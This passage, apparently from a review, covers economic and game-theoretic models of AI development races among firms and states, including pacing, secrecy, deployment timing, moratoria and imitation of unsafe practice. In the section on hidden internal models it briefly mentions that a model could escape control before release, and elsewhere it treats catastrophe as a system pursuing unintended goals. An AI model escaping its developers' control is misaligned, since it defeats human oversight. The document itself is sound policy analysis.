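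The threat of a race can sustain pacing in this middle range. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever if the other stops. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. A firm may also lose little by trying restraint first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down against a rival that never does, then resumes racing when the rival catches up. It ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

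Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 2 and 6 percent, and firms facing a 3 percent hazard can now sustain pacing. This is more encouraging than models of risk compensation, because here a firm can also use the safety gain to advance without danger. But if the hazard rises gradually from zero as capability moves above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because the danger would last through a long pause.

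### When firms hide their internal models

Fudenberg and Koh represent the gap between a company's internal and released models as a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. A firm can secretly race during the delay and gain a lead that its rival cannot quickly erase, and a longer delay makes this more tempting.

With the numbers above and α = 0.3, the longest delay that pacing can survive under their formula is almost six years at a hazard of 10 percent a year, one year at 6 percent, and six months at 5.5 percent. Secrecy is thus most harmful when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. At 15 percent or more, pacing can survive any delay, because racing would be too risky even for a firm with a large secret lead.

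Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside organisations such as METR test their AI systems. Earlier disclosure never hurts in this model because each firm knows that the other is rational. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news does harm only if a rival might be a fanatic.

The model also assumes that an internal system is harmless and unprofitable until the firm deploys it. In practice, companies use internal models to speed up their own research, which makes secret racing more tempting, and a model could escape control before release, which makes such racing more dangerous. The tolerable delay could therefore be shorter or longer than these figures. A pause may also need closer monitoring as it goes on. Gan (2026) models two states in *Agreements Have a Clock* and finds that the time to respond to a secret advance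 shrinks as computing power grows.

### How much competition speeds things up

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models competing laboratories and quantifies the gap between racing and a common rule. It covers what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The calibrated race has three laboratories.

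Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year of it cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But slowing down also makes each dangerous level of capability last longer. In his calibration, if time brought no safety knowledge, laboratories would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

| Three laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
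|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without that limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and ignores benefits to customers and harm to outsiders. It nearly ends capability research, but takeoff takes only about four times as long, because computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the laboratories do. If every laboratory also had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent.

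Gan measures the pressure to race by how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a developer accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, which just offsets receiving profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires 0.083, 33 times as much. Part of the difference is an externality, since each laboratory bears only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The rest arises because a month's delay improves its rivals' chances of winning the commercial prize.

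The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. If he first stops the prize from rewarding speed, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, and the contest accounts for 91 percent of the improvement under the common rule. If he first makes each laboratory bear all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The average over both orders is 65 percent. The two causes reinforce each other, because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to safety.

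These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. His model is therefore not evidence that competition will produce an 18-month takeoff. When he lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent, the common rule still reduces it to 3.8 percent, but the contest's average contribution falls to 44 percent, so the externality becomes the larger cause.

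For some inputs the calibration breaks down, because no strength of contest makes laboratories choose the assumed 50 percent:

- Takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. This is a realistic possibility, since the median forecasts that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Laboratories would then go faster than he assumed even without a contest.
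- A 12-month pause at the start leaves the risk above about 49 percent.
- More than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having dangerous systems in use, and the rest from building stronger ones.

Laboratories still race in these cases. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens takeoff to 9 or 12 months, they put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. The breakdown mainly undermines the estimate of the contest's contribution.

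### One laboratory's restraint, open publication and audits

If only one of the three laboratories in Gan's model adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement from binding all three. Milder restraint by one laboratory gives a similar fraction of the improvement. If one laboratory limits its research share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do. If one laboratory slows only slightly, its rivals may even speed up when the prize is small compared with the rest of a laboratory's value.

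Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. This is partly because his laboratories choose a research share once and keep it, so none can respond to a breach. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, which is why they can sometimes keep to a safe pace without government intervention. The case for a binding rule is therefore strongest where rivals cannot see each other's research in time to react.

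In Gan's model, the pressure to race disappears if every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. They then all work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead. Each laboratory's research moves that shared frontier, and the laboratory has to consider all the danger this creates. The laboratories slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

Real publication would fall well short of this. Any delay gives the publisher a head start, laboratories can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan also treats catastrophe as a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and leaves out the danger that someone else uses the published findings to cause harm. That danger could easily outweigh the benefit of a slower race.

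Audits reduce risk less when they do not limit speed. Gan applies his model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on pace. He represents stronger safety requirements by raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. The laboratories respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, diverting computing power from serving customers. The risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, a large reduction but still far from the 4.1 percent that the same safety share would give under a common rule.

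More productive safety research has a similar effect. If it becomes 25 percent more productive and the laboratories don't change speed, the risk falls to 63 percent. But the laboratories respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Neither calculation covers an audit that finds a dangerous fault and stops a release.

### Deploying too early, or waiting for a rival's mistakes

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that waits can learn more about whether its system is safe. Two firms have each built a system that may be unsafe. Each can deploy it now, or spend the first period on a beta test and deploy in the second if the test finds no fault. The test never raises a false alarm but may miss a fault. Deployment always reveals any fault, and the firm then withdraws the system after paying for one period's harm. If a firm deploys first and its system proves safe, it keeps more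 than half the market when the other firm follows.

Suppose each firm's system has an independent 10 percent chance of being unsafe, the liability for harm is ten times a period's profit, and the test is perfect. Deploying an untested system then loses money on average in the first period, and the firms would jointly do best to test. Their actual choices depend on the first mover's advantage. The table gives one firm's expected profit, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas.

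| Share kept by first mover | Deploys early, rival tests | Both test | Both deploy early | Tests, rival deploys early | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.436 | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.455 | Both test |
| 60% | 0.476 | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.414 | Both test or both deploy early |
| 65% | 0.517 | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.374 | Both deploy early |

At 65 percent, each firm deploys early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had both tested. At 60 percent, a firm deploys early only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. A reliable sign that the rival is still testing could be enough to prevent the race at 60 percent, but it would make no difference at 65 percent.

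Firms can make the opposite error when tests are weak and the two systems are likely to share the same faults. Each firm can learn about its own system by watching what happens to its rival's. Suppose the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance of a fault is 14 percent, and the test finds three faults in four. Liability is still ten times a period's profit, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If one firm deploys early and the other waits, the first can expect to lose 0.02 and the second to gain 0.34. Together they would make 0.32, compared with 0.25 if both tested, but both test because neither wants to go first.

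Better tests do not steadily reduce either error. Once a firm can learn more from its own test than from a rival's experience, it has less reason to let the rival go first. If the rival deploys early, the firm then becomes more eager to do the same, because it could lose market share by waiting and would learn little.

The second outcome is an error from the firms' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that when a failure would do severe harm to society, it is best for both firms to wait, unless later benefits count for much more than present ones. Hesitation that costs the firms profit may then protect the public. Learning from deployment is also useful only if a firm can withdraw a faulty system before the harm becomes permanent, which is doubtful for the worst failures people fear from AI.

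For a single firm, Choi and colleagues calculate the liability that would make it deploy at the socially best time, which is the total damage divided by 1 + C, where C is the customers' benefit as a multiple of the firm's profit. If customers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should pay for half the damage. With two firms, the same liability makes waiting best for them jointly, but each may still gain by going first. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend reducing the advantage of going first, for example by supporting AI models that anyone can download and run, and regulating deployment directly where that is not enough. Direct regulation seems hard to avoid for the largest disasters, since a firm cannot pay for damage worth more than everything it owns.

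## Models of rival states deciding when to deploy

A government can make firms pay for the harm they cause, or forbid them to field an untested system. Rival states have no authority above them that can reliably do either, so researchers use models of races between states to look for conditions in which each state would hold back out of self-interest. As with the models of firms, the results follow from the models' assumptions and are not evidence of how states behave.

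### When the state behind gambles

Stafford and colleagues model two states that compete for a decisive military or political advantage from a new technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. In every period, a state can wait, field the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or field a weaker version that it understands better. Each state below level 3 then has a fixed chance of moving up a level. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works, so the danger would pass if both states waited long enough.

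An attempt to field the technology can bring victory, cause a disaster that hits both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on. More powerful versions are more likely to win. The risk of disaster is highest when a state works at the limit of its knowledge. If both states act in the same period, the one with the more powerful version goes first, or the order is random if the versions are equally powerful. Two versions can be the same weapon operated in different ways. For example, President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, which made the defence more reliable but raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war.

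Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. These are the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues with 1 subtracted from each, and e is always below 1. If the race never ends, each state's payoff is negative but smaller in size than e.

Take two states that are both at level 2 and plan to wait for level 3. Each has an even chance of winning, so waiting is worth −e/2. Suppose that fielding the weaker version ends the race with probability a, and that this includes a probability d of disaster. A state that tries it once can expect −d − (1 − a)e/2. This is better than waiting when

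e·a > 2d

When e·a is lower, neither state fields anything before it is safe, and the race carries no risk. When it is higher, the danger depends on the laggard, the state that is behind. At moderate enmity, or with technology too weak to win, the laggard waits and only the leader may field the technology. The risk then rises if the laggard catches up, because both states will field it. At high enmity, a laggard with reasonably effective technology fields it at once despite the risk. The risk then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance more safely.

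In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the laggard works at its limit and has an 11 percent chance of disaster per attempt, while the leader works one level below its limit and has a 1 percent chance. Suppose an attempt with level 1 technology ends the race 14 percent of the time, and research is too slow to matter. If the laggard's attempt ends the race, the result is a disaster 11 times in 14 and a victory 3 times in 14. If the laggard stays out, the leader eventually wins 13 times in 14 and causes a disaster once. The laggard still prefers to make attempts when enmity is above about 0.77. The overall chance of disaster is then 43 percent, compared with 7 percent if the laggard had caught up.

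A leader that expects the laggard to take this gamble has a reason to deploy sooner or to choose a more powerful version, because if it goes first and wins, the laggard never makes its more dangerous attempt. The laggard's desperation can therefore make both states less careful. The leader loses this motive if a disaster hurts only the state that causes it, but even then Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than a lopsided one.

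Other countries might conclude that they should help the laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues caution against adopting either approach as a general rule and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk.

### When safer technology leads to earlier use

The risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues warn of can be large. In an example with enmity at 0.3, a state that fields its most powerful version has a 25 percent chance of disaster per attempt. Neither state fields anything while one is ahead, and if they draw level they use only the weaker version, which carries a 5 percent risk. The overall chance of disaster is about 4 percent. If research cuts the 25 percent risk to 16 percent, both states field their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall chance of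 disaster rises to about 17 percent. Even if research cut the risk to 5 percent, the overall chance would be slightly above 5 percent, which is still higher than without the research.

As with the least careful firms, the same research is more likely to help when the states are bitter enemies, who may already be using their most dangerous versions. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. To do this, researchers would need to know how close the two states are to changing their behaviour, which outsiders could rarely judge.

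### How chance changes the effect of secrecy

Stafford and colleagues assume that each state knows the other's position. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the working paper behind their 2024 article, examine what happens when it does not. They start from Armstrong's model, in which a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer no longer wins with certainty. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

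exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

Here m is decisiveness. At m = 0, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning regardless of performance. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 62 percent chance of winning at m = 5 and 88 percent at m = 20. Armstrong's model is the case in which m is infinite.

The equilibrium is easiest to find for two states that know they are equally capable. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. As in Armstrong's no-information case, the gain is es times that rise, or es·mε/4, and the loss is ε/n, here ε/2. The two are equal when

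s = 2/(em)

up to a maximum of 1. More decisive races are therefore more dangerous. When one state is ahead, the two conditions have to be solved together. At e = 1 they give these results:

| Leader's advantage in capability | Chance of disaster at m = 5 | Chance of disaster when the better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 0% |

Chance makes a close race safer because cutting safety gives a state less of an advantage, but it makes a very unequal race more dangerous because a state that is behind and careless about safety sometimes wins.

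When states learn each other's capabilities, those far apart compete less, while those close together cut safety to get ahead. Armstrong's model makes the second effect as strong as possible, because the smallest lead wins everything. As chance plays a larger part in the outcome, close rivals gain less from a small cut in safety, and states that know they are far apart quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability can never rule out a close rival, so they stay reckless for longer.

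For µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery and colleagues find that private information is more dangerous when m is below about 6, and public information is more dangerous when m is above it. But at these values both risks are about 49.5 percent under Armstrong's own formulas, so a small change could reverse their order. It is a more robust finding that ignorance of one's own capability is never the more dangerous condition, and so is the finding that the case for secrecy weakens as chance plays a larger part.

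Emery and colleagues suggest that a race to advanced AI would be decisive if progress came mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if nobody knew which ideas would work. Hiding capabilities could reduce the risk in a decisive race and increase it in a less decisive one.

They also let the loser's carelessness cause harm. If a quarter of overall safety depends on the loser, two states with no information and e = 1 choose safety levels a quarter lower. Each state relies partly on the other's precautions, and the loser tends to be the weaker state, which cuts safety the most.

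Emery and colleagues illustrate their model with the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. Emery and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. They also note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Fear of a rival cannot explain those later risks, so the case only partly supports the model.

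### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might also persuade the laggard not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard gives up research towards a transformative form of AI and the leader shares its more ordinary discoveries. Each time the leader discovers something new, it passes on something older, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both start to race.

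The leader is then sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Accidents become rarer because only the leader tries out new technology, and the laggard adopts what the leader has shown to work. The model doesn't include a choice about testing, but a leader without a competitor would have less reason to hurry.

Whether the two sides can strike a bargain depends on the size of the gap between them. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has little to fear and would rather keep its discoveries. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. The laggard prefers to race if the lead is only one discovery, and the leader refuses to share if it is three or more.

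High stakes can make this bargain easier to reach. If losing the race costs only as much per year as research, rather than four times as much, the leader in the example does not share, whatever the gap. The narrow window also depends on ordinary discoveries being valuable enough to keep a distant laggard in the race. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind drops out anyway.

Sharing knowledge with the laggard can keep it out of the race when paying it to stay out would fail. Under a payment deal, the leader keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this starts racing before it is too late. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its promise.

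Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can sometimes hold even if the leader cannot detect secret research by the laggard, or if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. In the second case, the leader hands over technology on a fixed schedule. They do not test what happens when both problems occur at once, which is a serious gap for a deal between hostile states.

Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted little more than a ban. They added the promise of civilian technology after other countries objected, including some that could have built a bomb within a decade. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

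The treaty's share of the credit is uncertain. Many of its members also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and some studies link civilian nuclear assistance to a greater chance that the recipient will seek weapons. The nuclear powers already had the bomb when they made the offer, whereas a similar AI bargain would have to hold while the leader was still trying to reach its breakthrough.

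### When a moratorium serves both states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would each choose to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power and research.
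- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control of the AI, C, is measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far chance can override a lead. It is the inverse of Emery and colleagues' m.

Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, both states face a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A pausing state takes every precaution and can still win, but more slowly, so the "moratorium" amounts to a delay until the technology is safe.

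Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, where 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. Respondents were estimating the total risk from advanced AI, but the figure used in the model should include only the part of that risk that a pause would remove.

Suppose the states are equally capable, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent and its expected value is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls below 0.5 once C exceeds 1.6, and a mutual pause then becomes stable. The model's formulas give these thresholds for equal states:

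| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing pays even against a racing rival if C is at least | The same two thresholds as maximum enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 0.39 and 0.10 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.39 and 0.10 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.57 and 0.32 |

Between the two thresholds, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause and otherwise races, so diplomacy can determine whether they pause or race. Below the lower threshold, a promise to pause would not hold, because each state would gain by breaking it.

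The last column follows from the payoffs, under which enmity equals W/(1 + C). In Armstrong's model, low enmity already meant that catastrophe was worse than defeat, though Roussel and colleagues present this as an addition. The main new feature of their model is the choice between only two policies.

Limiting states to two options favours the moratorium. If a state could cut its precautions very slightly, a mutual pause would be stable only from a C of about 4, or an enmity of 0.2, which is also what 2/(em) gives for m = 10. Roussel and colleagues defend the two options as closer to how governments decide, but their model leaves out states that announce a pause and quietly let a little research continue.

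Unequal states may choose different policies. If W = 1, σ = 0.1 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both follow the same policy, then for C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the laggard races, each regardless of what the other does, which again makes the laggard the more dangerous state.

### Whether racing serves a state's own interest

The case for racing depends on how much a country loses by falling behind. In the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that falling behind China in AI would be worse for the United States than falling behind the Soviet Union would have been in the Cold War. The United States could have closed a missile gap by building more missiles, but better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. Thiessen takes this point from Chris Brose, the president of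 the defence company Anduril, who wants as much care as possible without a slowdown.

The AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to "get safety right" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In the one-shot models, a large lead does make the leader safer.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept many of the racers' assumptions and still conclude that racing is against a state's own interest. They give each outcome an illustrative score, where only the order matters, and then revise two of the scores.

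| Outcome for one state | Score in the case for racing | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival does not | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| The rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 |

A mutual race gets a lower score because it raises several risks at once, including loss of control, misuse and preventive war. Making AI follow its builders' intentions would address only some of these. Racing also makes testing less useful, because learning that a system is unsafe helps little if the state cannot stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it.

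They lower the score for racing alone because being first may not bring domination. A rival could steal the leading system or sabotage the data centres that run it, and a small lead might not produce military superiority. Bauschard (2026) raises a similar objection in *The Race to What?* to the claim by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. He asks how a slight advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

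Under the revised scores, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore need two further claims. The first is that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as shared safety research, which would tip the balance towards restraint. The second is that racing makes the rival more likely to race, so a state cannot treat its rival's choice as fixed. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

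In the moratorium model, between equal states with σ = 0.1, holding back against a rival that is sure to race is the better choice only if a disaster is about ten times as bad as losing. Someone who expects the disaster to be human extinction may well think it is that bad, but the same model favors racing for someone who expects a serious but recoverable accident and permanent subjection after a defeat.

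Whether a rival will race is partly a factual question. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they point out that the United States has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. They warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, but it counts against treating a Chinese race as certain. Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to accept an American lead without going to war, and Washington to use that lead to work on safety, which the current administration has shown little interest in doing.

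Rendall and colleagues want states to share solutions for keeping AI under control, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This conflicts with Stafford and colleagues' warning about small safety advances. The warning applies less to measures that, like those locks, guard against accidents without making a first strike more attractive.

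The leader may also lose less by slowing down than the racers fear. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and argues that this matters more than being a few months ahead in research. As AI improves, computing power can increasingly do the work of researchers and soldiers, so the country with more of it could slow down and still respond if a rival kept going. The argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and on American companies being able to combine their computing power if China combined its own.

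## Models in which unsafe practice spreads by imitation

The models so far assume that firms and states work out their best reply to what their rivals will do. In practice, a manager who sees a competitor skip a check and win customers may do the same. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists first used to study how traits spread among animals, models this kind of imitation. Each player in a population follows some practice and earns a payoff from contests with others. Now and then a player compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's practice, with a probability that rises with how much more the other earns. Occasionally a player tries a practice at random. Researchers use these models to find which practice prevails in the long run.

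In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) concede that large AI companies may look further ahead than small ones and imitate less. The assumption that firms imitate each other therefore fits the many firms that build AI products better than the few that build the most powerful models.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts set out the basic model in *To regulate or not* (2020). Two developers race to complete W development steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost, c, for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1. (In the earlier models, s stood for the safety level.) In each round the two also share a small income, b, from products they already sell.

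The first developer to finish wins a prize, B, and the two split it if they finish together. A developer that was unsafe throughout then loses everything with probability p. If it skipped precautions in only half the rounds, the probability is p/2. This setback doesn't affect the rival, which keeps what it has earned.

Payoffs are averages per round. Two safe developers each receive half the prize after W rounds, which is B/2W per round. An unsafe developer needs only W/s rounds, so beating a safe rival is worth sB/W per round before the risk of a setback. When the prize is large and the race short, b and c hardly matter. With s = 1.5 and B/W set to 1, the payoffs to one developer are:

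| Setback risk (p) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.675 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 |

### The two thresholds

Mutual safety pays more than mutual haste when 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

At s = 1.5, this threshold is 33 percent. Whether safe practice spreads depends on a second comparison. A practice is risk-dominant if it earns more, on average, against an opponent that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe developers earn 1/2 against safe opponents and nothing against unsafe ones. Unsafe developers earn (1 − p)s and (1 − p)s/2. Safe practice is therefore risk-dominant when 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)·3s/2, or

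p > 1 − 1/(3s)

which is 78 percent at s = 1.5. The two thresholds create three ranges of risk:

- Below 33 percent, unsafe practice spreads, and the developers are better off for it.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe practice spreads although all developers would earn more if all were safe. Han and his co-authors call this the dilemma zone.
- Above 78 percent, safe practice spreads and is also better for the developers.

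Risk dominance matters because imitation has a tipping point. At a risk of 70 percent, a single unsafe developer among safe ones earns less than they do, but once about 18 percent of the population is unsafe, unsafe developers earn more and others copy them. At a risk of 90 percent, the unsafe share has to pass 82 percent before this happens. Random experiments push a population over the 18 percent threshold far more often than over the 82 percent one.

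In the upper part of the dilemma zone, above 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 percent, mutual safety is still a Nash equilibrium, so two developers that trusted each other could keep to it. Below 67 percent, a developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does.

The thresholds depend very differently on speed. If skipping precautions makes a developer only 5 percent faster, then at any risk above about 5 percent developers do better if they all take precautions, yet unsafe practice still spreads at risks up to 68 percent. This is because a developer with even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, as in Armstrong's model.

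Haste benefits the developers in the lowest range of risk only because a prize is worth more to them the sooner it arrives. If timing didn't affect its value, each of two unsafe developers would expect (1 − p)/2 of the prize and each of two safe ones 1/2, so mutual safety would be better at any risk. Unsafe practice would still spread at risks up to 67 percent. The case for haste is therefore much stronger for a drug that saves lives each month than for a product valued mainly for beating a competitor.

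### More developers, retaliation and longer races

With N developers in each race, the first threshold stays the same, but the second becomes 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At s = 1.5, it rises from 78 percent with two developers to 88 percent with three and 94 percent with five. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and that developer beats all the safe ones.

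The threat of retaliation does not help in a short race. Han and his co-authors add developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in other repeated games. Adding them does not change the second threshold, because an unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and a developer that then matches its speed never catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can deter each other because no single early lead decides the contest. Conditional developers do better in the imitation model that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses to interpret the choices of human players.

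In a short race, the prospect of being caught does not deter unsafe developers if being caught costs them only one round's income. In a very long race, that income matters more than the distant prize, so safe and conditionally safe practice can spread even where the developers would earn more by taking risks.

This reversal depends on how expensive safety is. In the main example, b is 4 and c is 1, so precautions consume half of a safe developer's share of the income. If nobody checks for unsafe practice, two unsafe developers then earn more than two safe ones up to a setback risk of 50 percent. If precautions took only 5 percent of that share, the unsafe developers would earn more only up to a risk of 5 percent. The recommendation to encourage risk-taking in long races is therefore weak where testing costs little compared with sales.

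### Punishment, rewards and over-regulation

Rules against haste raise the developers' payoffs only in the dilemma zone. At s = 1.5 and a risk of 60 percent, making both developers safe raises each one's payoff from 0.3 to 0.5. At a risk of 10 percent, the same change lowers the payoff from 0.675 to 0.5, a loss of about a quarter. In these models, "over-regulation" refers to this loss. To avoid it, a regulator would have to know both the risk and the speed advantage, which are hard to measure before a technology is in wide use.

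*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which a safe developer can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge, but this slows the punisher too. In a race of 100 steps at s = 1.5, punishment that takes 0.75 off both speeds lowers the second threshold from 78 to 67 percent. If punishment stops both developers completely, the threshold falls to 33 percent and the dilemma disappears. Punishment can therefore make safe practice spread even when it stops the punisher as well.

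A safe developer can also reward another safe one by helping it go faster, though doing so slows the giver down. This lowers the threshold only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. A reward that adds 1 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's lowers the threshold to 67 percent. Developers that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it, so givers stay rare. Even so, the givers help safe practice displace unsafe practice.

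Punishment usually works better than rewards in the dilemma zone. When the risk is low, though, severe punishment that is easy to impose discourages haste that would have benefited the developers, and rewards don't have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while the danger of a technology is unknown, and suggest strong sanctions for products known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft models and medical products.

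Another way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only broken promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can agree to be safe. If one cheats, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it. A developer that refuses to promise goes unpunished, and when the risk is low, such developers take over. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful developers keep their promise to a partner that also promises, race unsafely against anyone else, and punish cheats. Nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. However, if punishing a cheat also sets the punisher back, some developers promise safety and then cheat.

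A regulator also needs a reason to look for faults. Bova and colleagues model private regulators that a government licenses to check AI companies. Paying these regulators only for catching unsafe companies fails, because companies behave safely while a regulator has good testing tools. The regulator then finds nothing, earns nothing and stops paying for the tools, and unsafe practice returns. Paying every regulator that has not let an unsafe company through works better. The payment has to cover only the extra cost of good tools, but the government must be able to discover what a regulator missed.

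In the main example, good regulators catch 60 percent of unsafe companies and slow them to half the speed of safe ones. A government agency with the same detection rate would deter all unsafe practice in the dilemma zone, while the private regulators deter only part of it. But the agency would also keep punishing companies when risk is low, whereas private regulators mostly stop investing then.

### Unequal developers

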